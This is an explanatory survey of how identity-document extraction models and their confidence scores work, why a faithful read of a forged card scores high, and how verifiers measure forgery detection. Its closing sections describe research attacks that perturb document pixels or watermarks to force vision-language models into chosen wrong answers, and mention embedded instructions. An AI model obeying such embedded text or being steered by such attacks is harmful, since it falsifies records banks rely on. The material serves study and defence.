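# Forged identity documents and the AI models that read them with high confidence

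## How machines read identity documents, and where a forgery can enter

Remote identity verification means establishing who a person is from pictures sent over the internet, usually one of an identity document and one of the person's face. Banks use it for "know your customer" (KYC) checks, which financial firms must make to identify their clients, and telecom firms and online platforms run similar checks before opening an account. Software does most of the reading. Optical character recognition (OCR) converts the printed text in an image into characters, and an extraction model turns a document image into named fields such as surname, date of birth and document number. Many newer extraction models are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and produce text.

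An extraction model can transcribe a forged card without error, because the false name or date is clearly printed on it. Its extraction confidence, a score for how likely a value is to match the print, can then be justifiably high. The score does not measure whether the card is genuine, so another part of the system has to check that.

### The path of one card

When an applicant opens a bank account on a phone, they usually photograph their identity document and the service compares the image with a selfie, as Korshunov, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) describe in *FantasyID*. Photographing the document introduces uneven light, blur, tilt and compression. In *From Forgeries to Foundation Models*, a survey of identity document forgery and its detection, Das, C and Ramachandra (2026) point out that these defects can hide signs of tampering as well as expose them.

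Next, software finds the card in the photograph, crops the image to it, turns it upright and may also cut out single fields. The detector in *Field-Localized Forgery Detection for Digital Identity Documents* (2026) draws boxes around the face, the name and several dates so that later steps can process each crop separately. Field extraction then produces a short list of labelled values, often in JSON, a text format that other programs can parse.

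Document authentication is the step that checks for forgery. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require a service to confirm that a document has the right format, has security features and shows no sign of counterfeiting or tampering. If the document has a machine-readable zone (MRZ), the software must also compare it with the ordinary print. The MRZ is the set of lines on a passport or ID card that contain standardized characters and check digits. Some documents have a chip that allows a cryptographic check, but many remote services cannot read it.

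Face comparison checks the portrait on the card against a selfie or short video. For automated one-to-one comparison, NIST allows at most one false match in 10,000 comparisons and one missed true match in 100.

The service then approves the application, refuses it or hands it to an employee. Engineers call it straight-through processing when the extracted data is approved without human review. Not every firm permits this. *A Multistage Extraction Pipeline for Long Scanned Financial Documents* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes KYC work at the Singapore bank OCBC, where analysts must confirm or correct every field extracted from audit reports and payslips before a decision. Even that review mostly checks whether the data matches the page, rather than whether the document is genuine.

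The last stage is storage. The customer record holds typed values, so a birth date from a forged card looks the same there as one from a genuine card. Das and colleagues also identify attacks on these late stages, such as altering a score, a log or the reply sent to the client's systems. These attacks are intrusions into the service's software and need no forged document.

### Three questions about one picture

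A service has to use the same upload to determine what the document says, whether it is genuine, and whether the person presenting it is its holder. NIST's guidelines separate this work into three steps. Resolution gathers the evidence and personal details, validation confirms that both are authentic and accurate, and verification ties the document to the applicant. An extraction model helps with resolution by reading what the document says, but its output does not establish whether the document is genuine or belongs to the applicant.

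Any combination of answers is possible. A borrowed passport is genuine and is read correctly, but the wrong person is holding it. A card that combines the applicant's own photograph with somebody else's details is also read correctly, and the face comparison succeeds because of the forgery. A successful comparison shows only that the two faces match. Korshunov and colleagues write that services compare the image with a selfie "to validate the authenticity of the document", and firms may well use the comparison that way, but the *FantasyID* dataset itself contains more than a thousand images with a swapped face.

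Accurate reading does help indirectly with authenticity. Comparing the MRZ with the printed text works only if the software has read both correctly. NIST also requires services to check the name, birth date and other core details against the issuing authority or another credible source, and a service cannot look up a name it has misread. These checks catch a forger who changes a date in only one place or invents a person. They are less effective against a consistent forgery that uses a real person's details.

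### Three designs of extraction model

The oldest design runs OCR and then a field parser, which assigns each piece of text to a field. *Decentralized Infrastructure for Digital Notarizing, Signing and Sharing Files using Blockchain* (2026) contains a simple example. The program converts the picture to grey, sharpens the contrast between text and background, and applies a template that gives the position of each field in pixels. Tesseract, an open-source OCR engine, reads the text inside each box, and pattern rules check that dates are in a valid format. The program reached 94.2% accuracy on 20 layouts of invoices and ID cards, at about a third of a second per document. It depends on rigid layouts, so a redesigned card needs a new template. More flexible systems replace the template with a learned model that uses the words and their positions, or with a language model that receives the OCR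 text.

OCR-free models produce an answer from a document image without a separate OCR step. *OCR-free Document Understanding Transformer* (2021) introduced Donut, the best-known early example. Its encoder splits the image into patches and converts them into numerical features. A text decoder uses these features to produce the output one word fragment at a time, including the markers that separate fields, and a last step converts the sequence into JSON. In training, the decoder receives the correct text so far and learns to produce the next fragment. The model produces no intermediate transcript that someone could inspect, and if the output is badly structured, the affected field is lost.

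General VLMs also use the OCR-free strategy, as Walser, Fadel Argerich and Fürst (2026) observe in *The Right Information Extraction Pipeline Depends on the Document*, but the operator names the fields to extract in a prompt written in ordinary language. In *Joint Extraction Matters* (2025), for example, a model returns the subtotal, tax and total of a receipt from one query. Basu Bir, Christlein and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Structure*, compared eight small models on museum and archive records and found that only four accepted a custom list of fields. Three of those four, Gemma-3, Phi-3.5-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, returned valid JSON in roughly 95 to 100% of cases. Donut and two other models with fixed prompts returned valid JSON far less often, even after further training on the records.

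The best design depends on the document. Walser and colleagues found that VLMs did better on registration forms, where the position of the text matters, and small text-only models did better on contracts. An ID card is presumably closer to a form. On bank cheques, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports little difference between giving OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the OCR text and giving it the image. The F1 score, which penalizes both missing and superfluous values and has a maximum of 1, was 0.994 with the text and 0.963 with the image for the amount, and 0.769 and 0.791 for the date. Every commercial system in the comparison had trouble with dates. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 304 correct dates and 686 wrong ones. Fine-tuned models did better because they had learned to copy the one relevant region, while the commercial systems tended to list every string that looked like a date. Newer models have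 replaced GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the same mistake is easy to make on an ID card, which has dates of birth, issue and expiry.

Grab, a Southeast Asian company that offers rides, deliveries and financial services, has described how it built such a model for ID cards, driver's licences and registration certificates. Its traditional OCR system handled the variety of document templates poorly, and proprietary language models were slow, made errors in the region's languages and sometimes invented text. Grab therefore chose Qwen2-VL 2B, an open model with two billion parameters. To prepare training data, it used an internal pipeline called Documint, which finds the document, corrects its orientation, runs OCR and sorts the text into fields. A human reviewer then refined the labels. A light form of fine-tuning worked for Indonesian documents but not for Thai or Vietnamese ones. Retraining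 all the parameters raised accuracy by 70 percentage points on Thai documents and 40 on Vietnamese ones. The team then joined the model's image encoder to a smaller language model, making a model of about one billion parameters. It ran faster, and its accuracy was within three percentage points of the larger model's on most document types.

Grab reports how accurately and quickly the model reads, but gives no results for forged cards. The model's job is to extract text, and these measures are typical. Basu Bir and colleagues count character errors against a reference transcription, and Walser and colleagues count fields that match a reference value. By either measure, a model that copies a forged birth date exactly is scored as correct. Training also rewards the model for reproducing the text on the page, and a request for a list of fields doesn't include a question about where that text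 came from.

### How forgeries differ

A bona fide document was issued by the proper authority and has not been altered. A tampered document is a genuine document, or an image of one, in which someone has changed a field or the portrait. A synthetic document is an image created from scratch rather than from a genuine document. Das and colleagues further divide forgeries by the skill and tools needed to make them.

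| Class | What changes | Traces that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Manual edit | The forger replaces a text field with ordinary image software | Wrong font or weight, uneven spacing, breaks in the background |
| Region copied between documents | A portrait, signature or text field from a document of the same type takes the place of the original | Visible edges, mismatched noise or lighting around the patch |
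| AI-assisted edit | A generative model redraws a field or portrait | Odd noise patterns or synthesis errors in the redrawn area |
| Wholly synthetic document | A generative model produces the entire image | Faults in layout, contradictions between fields |

Forgers can tamper with a document by editing it manually, copying regions or using AI tools. These methods overlap, since changing a date can involve crude retouching or a careful reconstruction of the font and background. To deceive the face comparison, forgers can leave the text alone and morph the portrait, blending faces so that the picture plausibly matches more than one person.

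These classes of forgery pose very different problems for people who build forgery detectors, but they hardly differ for an extraction model. If anything, a better forgery should be easier to read, because crooked letters from a clumsy edit may cause OCR errors that the right font and alignment would avoid.

### Two ways in

A forgery can reach the service by two routes. In a presentation attack, someone shows a forged, printed or screen-displayed document to the camera. In an injection attack, the forged image bypasses the camera and enters digitally, for example through an upload page or a compromised camera stream.

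The way a document is presented to the camera leaves physical traces in the image. A photograph of a screen tends to show moiré, a wavy interference pattern between the screen's grid and the camera's sensor. A print shows the printer's fine dot pattern and the texture of the paper or plastic. Das and colleagues note that reprinting and lamination can also help the forger by suppressing the weaker marks of an edit.

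Injection adds none of this, so a detector that looks for moiré or printing dots has little to detect. Other evidence may survive, such as noise that differs between the original and altered areas, blurred boundaries and breaks in compression. To build a demanding test, Korshunov and colleagues printed 362 invented ID cards on plastic, captured each with two phones and an office scanner, and then altered faces and text in the resulting images. Most of each altered image still came from a camera or scanner, so a check of whether the whole image resembles a photograph of a plastic card may well miss the altered patch.

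In Biometric Update's trade-press report *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*, the laboratory director Kévin Carta explains that attackers have a motive to bypass the camera because good liveness detection, which tests whether a live subject is in front of it, easily recognizes a screen. NIST asks for measures against both attacks presented to the camera and attacks that bypass it: live capture with a check that the document is physically present, technical controls that look for virtual cameras and device emulators, and analysis of every submitted image for manipulation. It concedes that live capture and presentation attack detection do not cover every case.

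Test standards follow the same division. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023) covers only attacks at the capture device. A European specification, SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), covers injection attacks but not presentation attacks. A buyer therefore can't use a laboratory result under one standard to judge how well a system detects the other kind of attack. Both standards concern biometrics such as faces and fingerprints, but document researchers have borrowed from them.

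### Faithful reading and misreading

Suppose a genuine card gives the year of birth as 2009, but the applicant needs to be an adult. A forger changes the printed year to 1999. The extraction model correctly reads the altered year as 1999, as would any person who looked at the card.

Now suppose the card still shows 2009 to a person, but someone has prepared the image so that the model misreads it as 1999. One way to do this is with an adversarial perturbation, a small change to the pixels that is computed to make a model give a wrong answer. Another is with an embedded instruction, text placed in a document so that a model follows it as a command instead of reading it as data.

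Both failures leave the bank with the same false record, but they need different remedies. An employee who compares the record with the image will notice the misreading at once, but will find no discrepancy when the model has correctly read an altered year. A more robust extraction model would prevent the misreading, yet it would also read the altered year more reliably. Only evidence about the document itself, or from outside it, can help detect the alteration.

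A practical way to distinguish a misreading from an accurate reading of forged content is to check whether a careful person, looking at the same image, would write down the same value. Text too faint for a person to notice therefore counts as a misreading, even if the model transcribes it perfectly. Ordinary mistakes, such as reading a 3 as an 8 on a blurred card, are misreadings without an attacker. A single document can also combine both problems, with an altered date in one field and a hidden instruction elsewhere.

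### Counting the errors

Extraction accuracy is silent about forgery, so document authentication needs measures of its own. APCER (attack presentation classification error rate) is the share of attack documents that a system wrongly accepts as genuine. BPCER (bona fide presentation classification error rate) is the share of genuine documents that it wrongly rejects as attacks. Most detectors give each document a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a document passes. Imagine a test with 100 forged and 200 genuine cards:

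| Threshold | Forged cards accepted | APCER | Genuine cards rejected | BPCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 of 100 | 20% | 10 of 200 | 5% |
| 0.7 | 10 of 100 | 10% | 20 of 200 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 1 of 100 | 1% | 120 of 200 | 60% |

A stricter threshold lets fewer forgeries through but turns away more honest customers. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where APCER and BPCER are equal, here 10%. It is convenient for ranking detectors, but few banks would accept one forgery in ten, and the same detector is unusable at the strict setting. Das and colleagues therefore warn against reading the EER alone and also report BPCER at a fixed APCER of 1%. In this example, that BPCER is 60%. The middle row would just meet NIST's limits for automated document checks, which are 0.1 each for false acceptance and false rejection.

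In research papers, "false positive" can mean either of two opposite errors. ISO/IEC use the term for a genuine presentation that the system flags as an attack. *FantasyID* treats genuine images as the positives, so a false positive there is a forgery that the system accepts as genuine.

An average over all attacks can also mislead, so ISO/IEC define APCER separately for each kind of attack instrument. They give the example of two systems tested against ten kinds. One detects every attack of nine kinds and none of the tenth, for an average of 90%. The other detects 85% of each kind. The first system has the better average, but its APCER for the tenth kind is 100%, and an attacker who discovers this can get past it every time.

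## What an extraction model's confidence score measures

Firms use an extraction model's confidence score to decide which records a person should look at. This score is separate from APCER and BPCER, which describe a check on the document. *Indonesian ID Card Extractor Using Optical Character Recognition and Natural Language Post-Processing* (2021) describes an early example, a program that scored every field on a card. An operator had to double-check fields that scored below 85 and could skip those above it. The program needed some such filter, since its F-score was 0.89 on 25 scanned cards and only 0.67 on 25 photographed ones.

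Microsoft's *Interpret and improve accuracy and confidence scores* defines field confidence as the estimated probability that a prediction is correct. Values that score 0.95 should be right about 19 times in 20, and a customer can use the score to decide which values to accept automatically. In AWS's *Amazon Textract AnalyzeID*, which describes a service that extracts fields from US passports and driver's licences, a prediction counts as correct if it matches reference values that a human annotator has corrected. An exact copy of a forged name would presumably count too.

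### Where the number comes from

Many scores start from the probabilities that a model computes as it writes its answer. The model produces a value one token at a time, a token being a word fragment or sometimes a single character. For an image x and a value y made of n tokens, the probability of the whole value is

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of the next token, given the image and the tokens so far. The product shrinks as the value gets longer. An address of 20 tokens at 0.98 each comes out at 0.67, although no single token is doubtful. A common remedy is to average the logarithms:

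field score = exp[(log P(y₁ | x) + … + log P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)) / n]

The address now scores 0.98, but averaging can hide one doubtful token. If a document number has nine tokens, eight with a probability of 0.99 and one with 0.5, the geometric mean is about 0.92, while the product is 0.46. One wrong character makes the whole number wrong, so some systems also use the lowest token probability in the field.

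Verbalized confidence is a score that the model includes in its answer when asked. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) prompted for the exact text of each field "as printed" and a confidence score in whole numbers from 0 to 100. The model generates this score the same way it generates the rest of its text, so the score need not match the token probabilities. Such scores tend to cluster near the top of the scale.

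A method that takes more compute is to run the same extraction several times with some randomness and count how often the most common value appears. This catches values that vary between runs, but it misses systematic mistakes, such as taking the due date for the issue date in every run. Repeated readings of a cleanly forged birth date should also agree, and they would all be correct transcriptions.

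A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Not every vendor promises this. LandingAI warns users of its document parser that a score of 0.80 does not mean an 80% chance of being correct, only less certainty than a score of 0.95. Such scores can still be useful for ranking extracted values. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct value scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

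The simple signals do poorly on that measure. In *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026) tested them on invoice fields extracted by OpenAI's GPT-4o and found an AUROC of 0.705 for average token probability, 0.692 for verbalized confidence and 0.744 for agreement across five samples. Kumar attributes many of the errors to the page itself. A model can transcribe noise from an unreadable patch with high token probabilities and still be wrong.

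### Two probabilities for one image

Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues (2026), in *VERDICT*, write the target of a confidence score as a formula. Their score estimates the probability that the extracted value equals a reference value, ignoring capitals and spaces, given a set of measured features. For an ID card the reference value is the print on the card, so the score estimates

r = P(extracted value matches the print | image)

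A verifier needs

g = P(document is genuine | image)

Even when the probability r that the model read a document correctly is high, the probability g that the document is genuine can have any value. The probability that both are true lies between r + g − 1 and the smaller of r and g. If r = 0.99 and g = 0.30, it is between 0.29 and 0.30, so almost all the doubt about the record is about whether the document is genuine.

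The score could still be indirect evidence of forgery if forged documents tended to score lower. Bayes' rule shows how much that would help. The odds that an approved document is forged equal the odds before the check, multiplied by

P(clears the threshold | forged) / P(clears the threshold | genuine)

Imagine 10,000 uploads, of which 1% are forged, and a threshold that 90% of genuine documents clear.

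| Forgeries that clear the threshold | Forged among approved documents | Forged among documents sent to review |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 45 of 8,955 (0.5%) | 55 of 1,045 (5.3%) |
| 90% | 90 of 9,000 (1.0%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| 95% | 95 of 9,005 (1.1%) | 5 of 995 (0.5%) |

In the middle row, forgeries make up 1% of the approved documents, the same share as in the uploads, however well the score predicts misreadings. In the last row, forgeries are slightly easier to read than genuine cards, so they make up a slightly larger share of the approved documents than of the uploads. They make up a smaller share of the review pile, and reviewers see only 5 of the 100 forgeries, which is a problem for a firm that relies on them to spot fakes.

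The pass rates are invented, but the last row is plausible. AWS lists wear from a purse or pocket among the things that make a card hard to read, and a date typed into an image last week has no such wear. Its list of "confounding variation" also includes busy background graphics, glossy laminate and poor light, and AWS designed AnalyzeID to ignore all of this while recognizing the text. That is sensible for an extraction model, but it also means ignoring some of the places where a document examiner would look for signs of tampering, such as a break in the background pattern behind a date.

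An extraction model can give fields high confidence scores even when it misidentifies the type of document. In a thread on AWS's support forum, *AWS Textract thinks non driver identification cards are driver licenses*, a user reported that AnalyzeID had labelled a non-driver ID card as a driver's licence. The output included an empty MRZ field with a confidence of 97.5%, and an AWS respondent reproduced the problem. This is a single anecdote, and nobody called the card forged.

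Vendors seem to recognize the difference. Google Cloud has offered a separate fraud detector alongside its ID extraction service. The detector checks for suspicious words and image manipulation.

### What a correct check digit proves

The machine-readable zone of a passport contains check digits that test whether it was read accurately, and this test has the same limits as a confidence score. The International Civil Aviation Organization's *Machine Readable Travel Documents* (2021) specifies the calculation. Letters take values from A = 10 to Z = 35. Software multiplies the characters' values by the repeating weights 7, 3 and 1, adds the products and divides the sum by 10. The remainder is the check digit.

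ICAO's specimen passport has the number L898902C3:

| Character | L | 8 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 2 | C | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 21 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| Weight | 7 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Product | 147 | 24 | 9 | 56 | 27 | 0 | 14 | 36 | 3 |

The products add up to 316, so the check digit is 6, which matches the specimen. If OCR misreads the first 8 as a B, the second product becomes 33, the sum rises to 325 and the remainder is 5. The software can then detect the error and read the line again.

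Some misreadings pass the check. The weights share no factor with 10, so an error in one character goes undetected only if the values of the correct and misread characters differ by a multiple of 10. L has a value of 21 and 1 has a value of 1, so a program that reads the initial L as a 1 gets a sum of 176 and a remainder of 6, and the check passes.

ICAO writes that the check digits "permit readers to verify that data in the MRZ is correctly ..." They can expose a forger who alters the number without updating the digit. But the rule for calculating them is public, so anyone can work out the right digit for a number that no government has issued. The specimen, for example, has a correct check digit even though its issuing state is the fictional Utopia.

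### Better predictors of misreading

Several recent systems improve the score by adding evidence from outside the extraction model. Jin and colleagues work at OCBC, the Singapore bank whose review process appeared earlier, and their aim is to approve extracted fields without a person. Their system computes 34 features for each value, in three groups:

- Perception covers legibility: sharpness, contrast and letter height around the value, easily confused characters such as 0 and O, and agreement between the VLM and a separate OCR engine.
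- Layout covers position. The system retrieves up to 50 earlier pages with a similar arrangement of text and estimates how likely this field is to appear where the value stands.
- Validation covers formats, checksums, arithmetic such as net plus tax equalling the total, and agreement with a second VLM.

A set of decision trees turns the features into a probability that the value is correct. Where the two VLMs disagree, the system keeps the value with the higher probability. The test ran Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on 500 real invoices from the DocILE dataset, 200 synthetic invoices from FATURA and 200 advertising order forms from VRDU. The models were right on only 52 to 64% of fields, so the test contained many errors that a good score should flag.

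| Documents | AUROC, verbalized (Qwen / Gemini) | AUROC, combined score | Auto-approved at 10% error, verbalized (Qwen / Gemini) | Auto-approved at 10% error, combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real invoices | 0.736 / 0.702 | 0.915 | 1.6% / 0.1% | 49.4% |
| Synthetic invoices | 0.614 / 0.597 | 0.997 | 0.1% / 7.0% | 72.3% |
| Advertising forms | 0.597 / 0.550 | 0.928 | 2.9% / 0.1% | 70.8% |

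The models' own signals, including agreement across five samples, had an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.74, compared with 0.90 to 0.99 for the decomposed score. An error rate of 10% is high for a bank. At 5%, the combined score still allowed approval of 28% of fields on real invoices, 68% on synthetic invoices and 41% on advertising forms.

When asked for the issue date of a broadcast confirmation, Gemini returned the date the page was printed, with a stated confidence of 0.995. The print was crisp and Gemini read it exactly. But the date was in the footer, where issue dates rarely appear, so the combined score, which includes layout features, was only 0.083. On an ID card, the same test might catch a model that returns the expiry date as the date of birth.

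Kumar's system, ExtractConf, prompts the same model to read a document in two ways. One prompt asks for a particular field, which pushes the model to answer even if the field is absent. The other asks it to scan the page and list the values it finds, so it tends to miss small print. A classifier combines the disagreements between the answers with token probabilities, OCR confidence, image quality and position. Its AUROC was 0.928, compared with 0.896 for a version using only the OCR features and 0.880 for one using only token probabilities and related measures.

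Kumar's headline result, from a test set of just 267 fields, is 99.1% accuracy on the 80% of fields with the highest scores. That figure is too high for that share of the fields. GPT-4o was right on only about 73% of all the fields, so even a perfect ranking could give no more than about 92% accuracy on the top 80%. The abstract attributes the 99.1% to the "top confidence band", which is possible if that band is small enough.

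VERDICT adds a second, smaller VLM without changing the extraction model. Harikrishnan and colleagues gave this smaller model the page and the values that Gemini 3 Flash had extracted, and had it mark where each value appears. A classifier then used the smaller model's internal activations to estimate whether each value was right. On documents like those in its training data, this method reached an AUROC of 0.914, compared with 0.730 for output probabilities. Further training and OCR checks raised it to 0.940. The system also scores the marked location, which it calls evidence. A high evidence score indicates that the marked location is correct, but has no bearing on whether the page is authentic.

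The improvement depended heavily on the documents resembling those the classifier was trained on. The best version's AUROC fell from 0.940 to 0.611 on shareholding notices and 0.783 on foreign-agent registration forms. Retraining the classifier on about 120 labelled fields from the new documents restored much of the location score's lost performance. Results for the values themselves were mixed, with AUROC rising from 0.605 to 0.799 on the notices but falling from 0.841 to 0.745 on the registration forms. AUROC was also 0.05 to 0.13 lower where a form had several fields of the same type. ID cards may well have that problem, since they carry three dates.

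An earlier system came closer to checking whether the document itself looked normal. In *HYCEDIS*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to compress and rebuild descriptions of ordinary document images. If the network rebuilt a new image's description badly, the system treated the image as an anomaly and passed an anomaly score to its confidence estimator. This raised AUROC from 0.869 to 0.881 on English receipts and from 0.863 to 0.901 on Japanese invoices. These modest gains concern extraction errors, and Nguyen and colleagues did not test the system on forgeries.

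### What a statistical guarantee covers

Jin and colleagues go beyond a score and attach a guarantee to it. Their system accepts a field if its probability of being correct is at least some threshold λ. It chooses λ on a separate set of labelled documents with Learn-Then-Test, a procedure that tests candidate thresholds statistically. The result has the form

P(error rate among accepted fields ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

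where α is the error the bank will tolerate and δ is the chance that the calibration sample misleads it. The guarantee requires no assumption about the shape of the data or the quality of the model. A poor score only means that fewer fields qualify.

An error here is a mismatch between the model's output and the reference transcription. If every document uploaded tomorrow were a sharply printed forgery and the model read them all correctly, the error rate would be zero, even though every resulting customer record would come from a forged document.

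The guarantee for transcription also depends on an assumption that can fail. Methods of this family, known as conformal prediction and conformal risk control, assume exchangeability, which means that shuffling new cases together with the calibration cases would make no statistical difference. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) points out that choosing which cases to accept disturbs exchangeability between calibration and test data, and recovers a usable version only for selection rules that ignore the order of the cases. Learn-Then-Test deals with selection by testing the error rate of the accepted cases directly, but it still needs calibration data that represents the cases that will arrive.

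An adversary has good reason to send inputs unlike the calibration data. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) explains that adversarial inputs break exchangeability and make the guarantee invalid. Changes too small to notice can sharply reduce coverage, which is how often the predicted set of answers contains the right one. Calibrating on attacked examples is a partial remedy. In *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, Qian and Xing (2025) found that, with a suitable attack strength in calibration, coverage stayed close to its target over a range of attack strengths in use. A full guarantee is harder to obtain because robust risk control needs the worst possible loss over a defined set of perturbations for every calibration example, which *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls "itself a certification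 problem".

These defences assume that the attacker alters the pixels without changing the correct reading, as in an adversarial perturbation. A forger who replaces a printed birth year changes the correct reading too, so even a model guaranteed to be perfectly robust would output the forged year.

The same mathematics could in principle bound the number of forgeries accepted, if each accepted forgery counted as an error. The bank would then need a calibration set of known forgeries similar to those it will receive, but forgers decide what those look like.

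### Catching forgeries by accident

The newer scores use more than the text, and a bad forgery should affect some of their features. A clumsy edit can leave a date blurred or out of line, and a fake made from scratch may have its fields in the wrong places. Jin and colleagues' layout features lower the score of an oddly placed value even if the model reads it perfectly.

The fields contain evidence of forgery. *Optical Font Recognition in Smartphone-Captured Images* (2018) notes that standards prescribe particular typefaces for identity documents, such as OCR-B for the MRZ, and shows a counterfeit that uses the wrong one. *Field-Localized Forgery Detection for Digital Identity Documents* reports that detectors trained on separate fields learn signs of tampering that carry over to other documents. Both systems are designed to detect forgery, but a confidence model trains on labels that record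 whether the transcription was right, so it learns to use an oddity only to the extent that it predicts a misreading. If strange but legible fields usually turn out to be transcribed correctly, the model learns to ignore the strangeness.

Blur lowers confidence because blurred text is hard to read. A retyped date that is suspiciously sharper than the text around it would, if anything, raise confidence. The layout features compare pages by which cells of a 32 by 32 grid contain text, regardless of the words or numbers in them. Changing a year in its original position therefore leaves the grid unchanged, or nearly so. A second VLM will read the same altered year, so its output will match the first model's.

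This is most likely to catch crude forgeries, such as those with misplaced text, a bad layout, or an MRZ line whose check digits are wrong. Even then, the system only sends the case to a reviewer, as it would a genuine card with a new design. The protection could also weaken over time, because Jin and colleagues' system adds each new template to its index of known layouts and treats it as familiar after a few appearances. They also suggest taking training labels from previously approved documents, but a forgery that was mistakenly approved would then count as a correct example.

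What a model is trained to do seems to matter a great deal. Das and colleagues describe a small vision-language model, trained to detect presentation attacks, that had an equal error rate of 0.93% on Chilean ID cards. General models without that training exceeded 45%.

Nobody knows how much extraction confidence happens to help in catching forgeries. No published experiment seems to have run one extraction model on genuine ID cards and on forged versions of the same cards, and compared the scores. Jin, Kumar, Harikrishnan and Nguyen all tested their systems on invoices, receipts or business forms, without labelled forgeries. There is a strong argument that a clean forgery will score high, but it is based on how these scores are built and trained rather than on direct tests.

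The experiment would not be hard to run, because the FantasyID dataset already contains photographs of invented cards and altered versions of those photographs. A researcher could pass both through an extraction model and count how many of each score above a given confidence threshold. Those counts would replace the made-up pass rates in the Bayes example with measured ones. The researcher would have to count each type of forgery separately, since a crudely pasted date and a carefully redrawn one could easily move the score in opposite directions.

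## Experiments that make a model read what is not on the page

A cleanly edited forgery can succeed even when the model reads it correctly. Researchers have also tested attacks that make the model misread a document, using either adversarial perturbations of the pixels or embedded instructions.

The first pixel attacks targeted OCR. In *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, Song and Shmatikov (2018) showed that small changes to a picture of text can alter the characters OCR extracts. Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfeit Answers*, cite that work as a precedent and attack OCR-free models.

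### One false answer on an invoice

Pintore and colleagues assume that the attacker has a complete copy of the model, including its parameters and the way it prepares images, and knows the exact question the system will send to the model. The attacker can alter the document image before uploading it but can't alter the question, just as an applicant can't edit a bank's prompt.

The attacker then looks for a change to the pixels that makes the model give a chosen answer:

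minimize L(x + δ, q, y\*) over δ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Here x is the original image, q the question, y\* the answer the attacker wants, δ the change to the image and ε the largest change allowed to any pixel. The loss L falls as the model becomes more likely to give y\*. The attacker calculates how a slight change in each pixel would affect L, adjusts every pixel in the direction that lowers L, cuts any change larger than ε back to ε, and repeats. A second version of the attack changes only a small patch of the page but allows larger changes to the pixels in it.

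The researchers tested Donut, introduced earlier, and Pix2Struct, a similar model with 282 million parameters, on 1,000 invoices with five questions each. They saved each altered image as an ordinary file and gave it to an unmodified copy of the model. An attack on a question counted as a success only if the model's answer matched the target exactly.

| Area changed | Pix2Struct | Donut |
|---|---|---|
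| Whole page | nearly 100% | just below 80% |
| Small patch | nearly 100% | below 20% |

The model's answers to the other questions mostly stayed the same. If this also held for an ID card, one field would be wrong and the rest would look normal.

The target outputs were stock phrases, such as "Unclear" and "Try later", rather than believable false values. Pintore and colleagues write that the method extends to any text, including a false payment amount, and nothing in the formula rules that out. But they did not measure how often it can replace one date with another. Both models also performed poorly on the unaltered invoices. On a scale where 100% means that every answer matches the reference, Pix2Struct scored about 51% and Donut about 41%.

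### Why several false answers are harder

The attack succeeded less often as the attacker tried to control more answers on the same page. Against Donut, success was close to zero with two answers, while against Pix2Struct it declined more gradually.

The scoring is part of the reason, since an attack on two questions counts only if both answers match exactly. If Donut's success rate of about 80% applied independently to each question, both would succeed about 64% of the time. The measured rate was far lower, so the two targets evidently interfered with each other. Both answers depend on features that the model computes from the same pixels, so a change that helps one answer can undo progress on the other.

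This matters for identity documents because an extraction model often returns all the fields of a card in one reply. To falsify only the birth date, an attacker has to change that value while keeping the name, the document number and the JSON format intact. That is a longer and stricter target output than a two-word answer. The invoice experiment doesn't show how often such an attack would work.

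### Confidence in a forced answer

Many confidence scores come from token probabilities, and the attack on Pix2Struct works on those probabilities directly. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the wanted answer:

L = −log P(y\* | x + δ, q), so P = e^(−L)

Lowering L from 4.6 to 0.05, for example, raises the probability of the false answer from 1% to 95%. A confidence score based on token probabilities should rise too, so by lowering L the attacker also makes the false answer look certain, without a separate step.

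The attack on Donut uses a different loss because the ordinary one stopped improving before the model gave the intended answers. Pintore and colleagues designed a loss that penalizes a target token only while some other token ranks above it. A token can rank first with a probability of only 0.4 if every alternative is less likely, so Donut may give a false answer with middling confidence.

All this is an inference from the two loss functions, because Pintore and colleagues do not report token probabilities. A score like the one Jin and colleagues built for invoices, which also uses a separate OCR engine or a second VLM, should be harder to manipulate, because the attacker computes the change for one model and the others would probably still output the printed value, which would not match.

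### From invoices towards identity documents

The invoice experiment shows that pixel changes can dictate a model's answer when the attacker knows everything about the model. It doesn't show whether such changes also work on a photographed card, on a larger model or on a model that the attacker can't inspect. Experiments from 2026 answer some of these questions.

Han, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial*, attacked two larger open models, Qwen2.5-VL (seven billion parameters) and InternVL2.5 (eight billion). They put a repeated text watermark on document pages and then altered only the pixels inside its letters. Their method needs no question or target answer, because it only pushes the model's internal description of the page away from that of the clean page. The attacker therefore can't choose which errors the model makes.

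On 1,285 pages with 5,349 questions, Han and colleagues counted how often an answer that had been right became wrong, irrelevant or absent:

| Mark on the page | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary watermark | 4.0% | 8.9% |
| Watermark with random noise | 5.2% | 8.3% |
| Watermark with computed changes | 96.8% | 71.9% |

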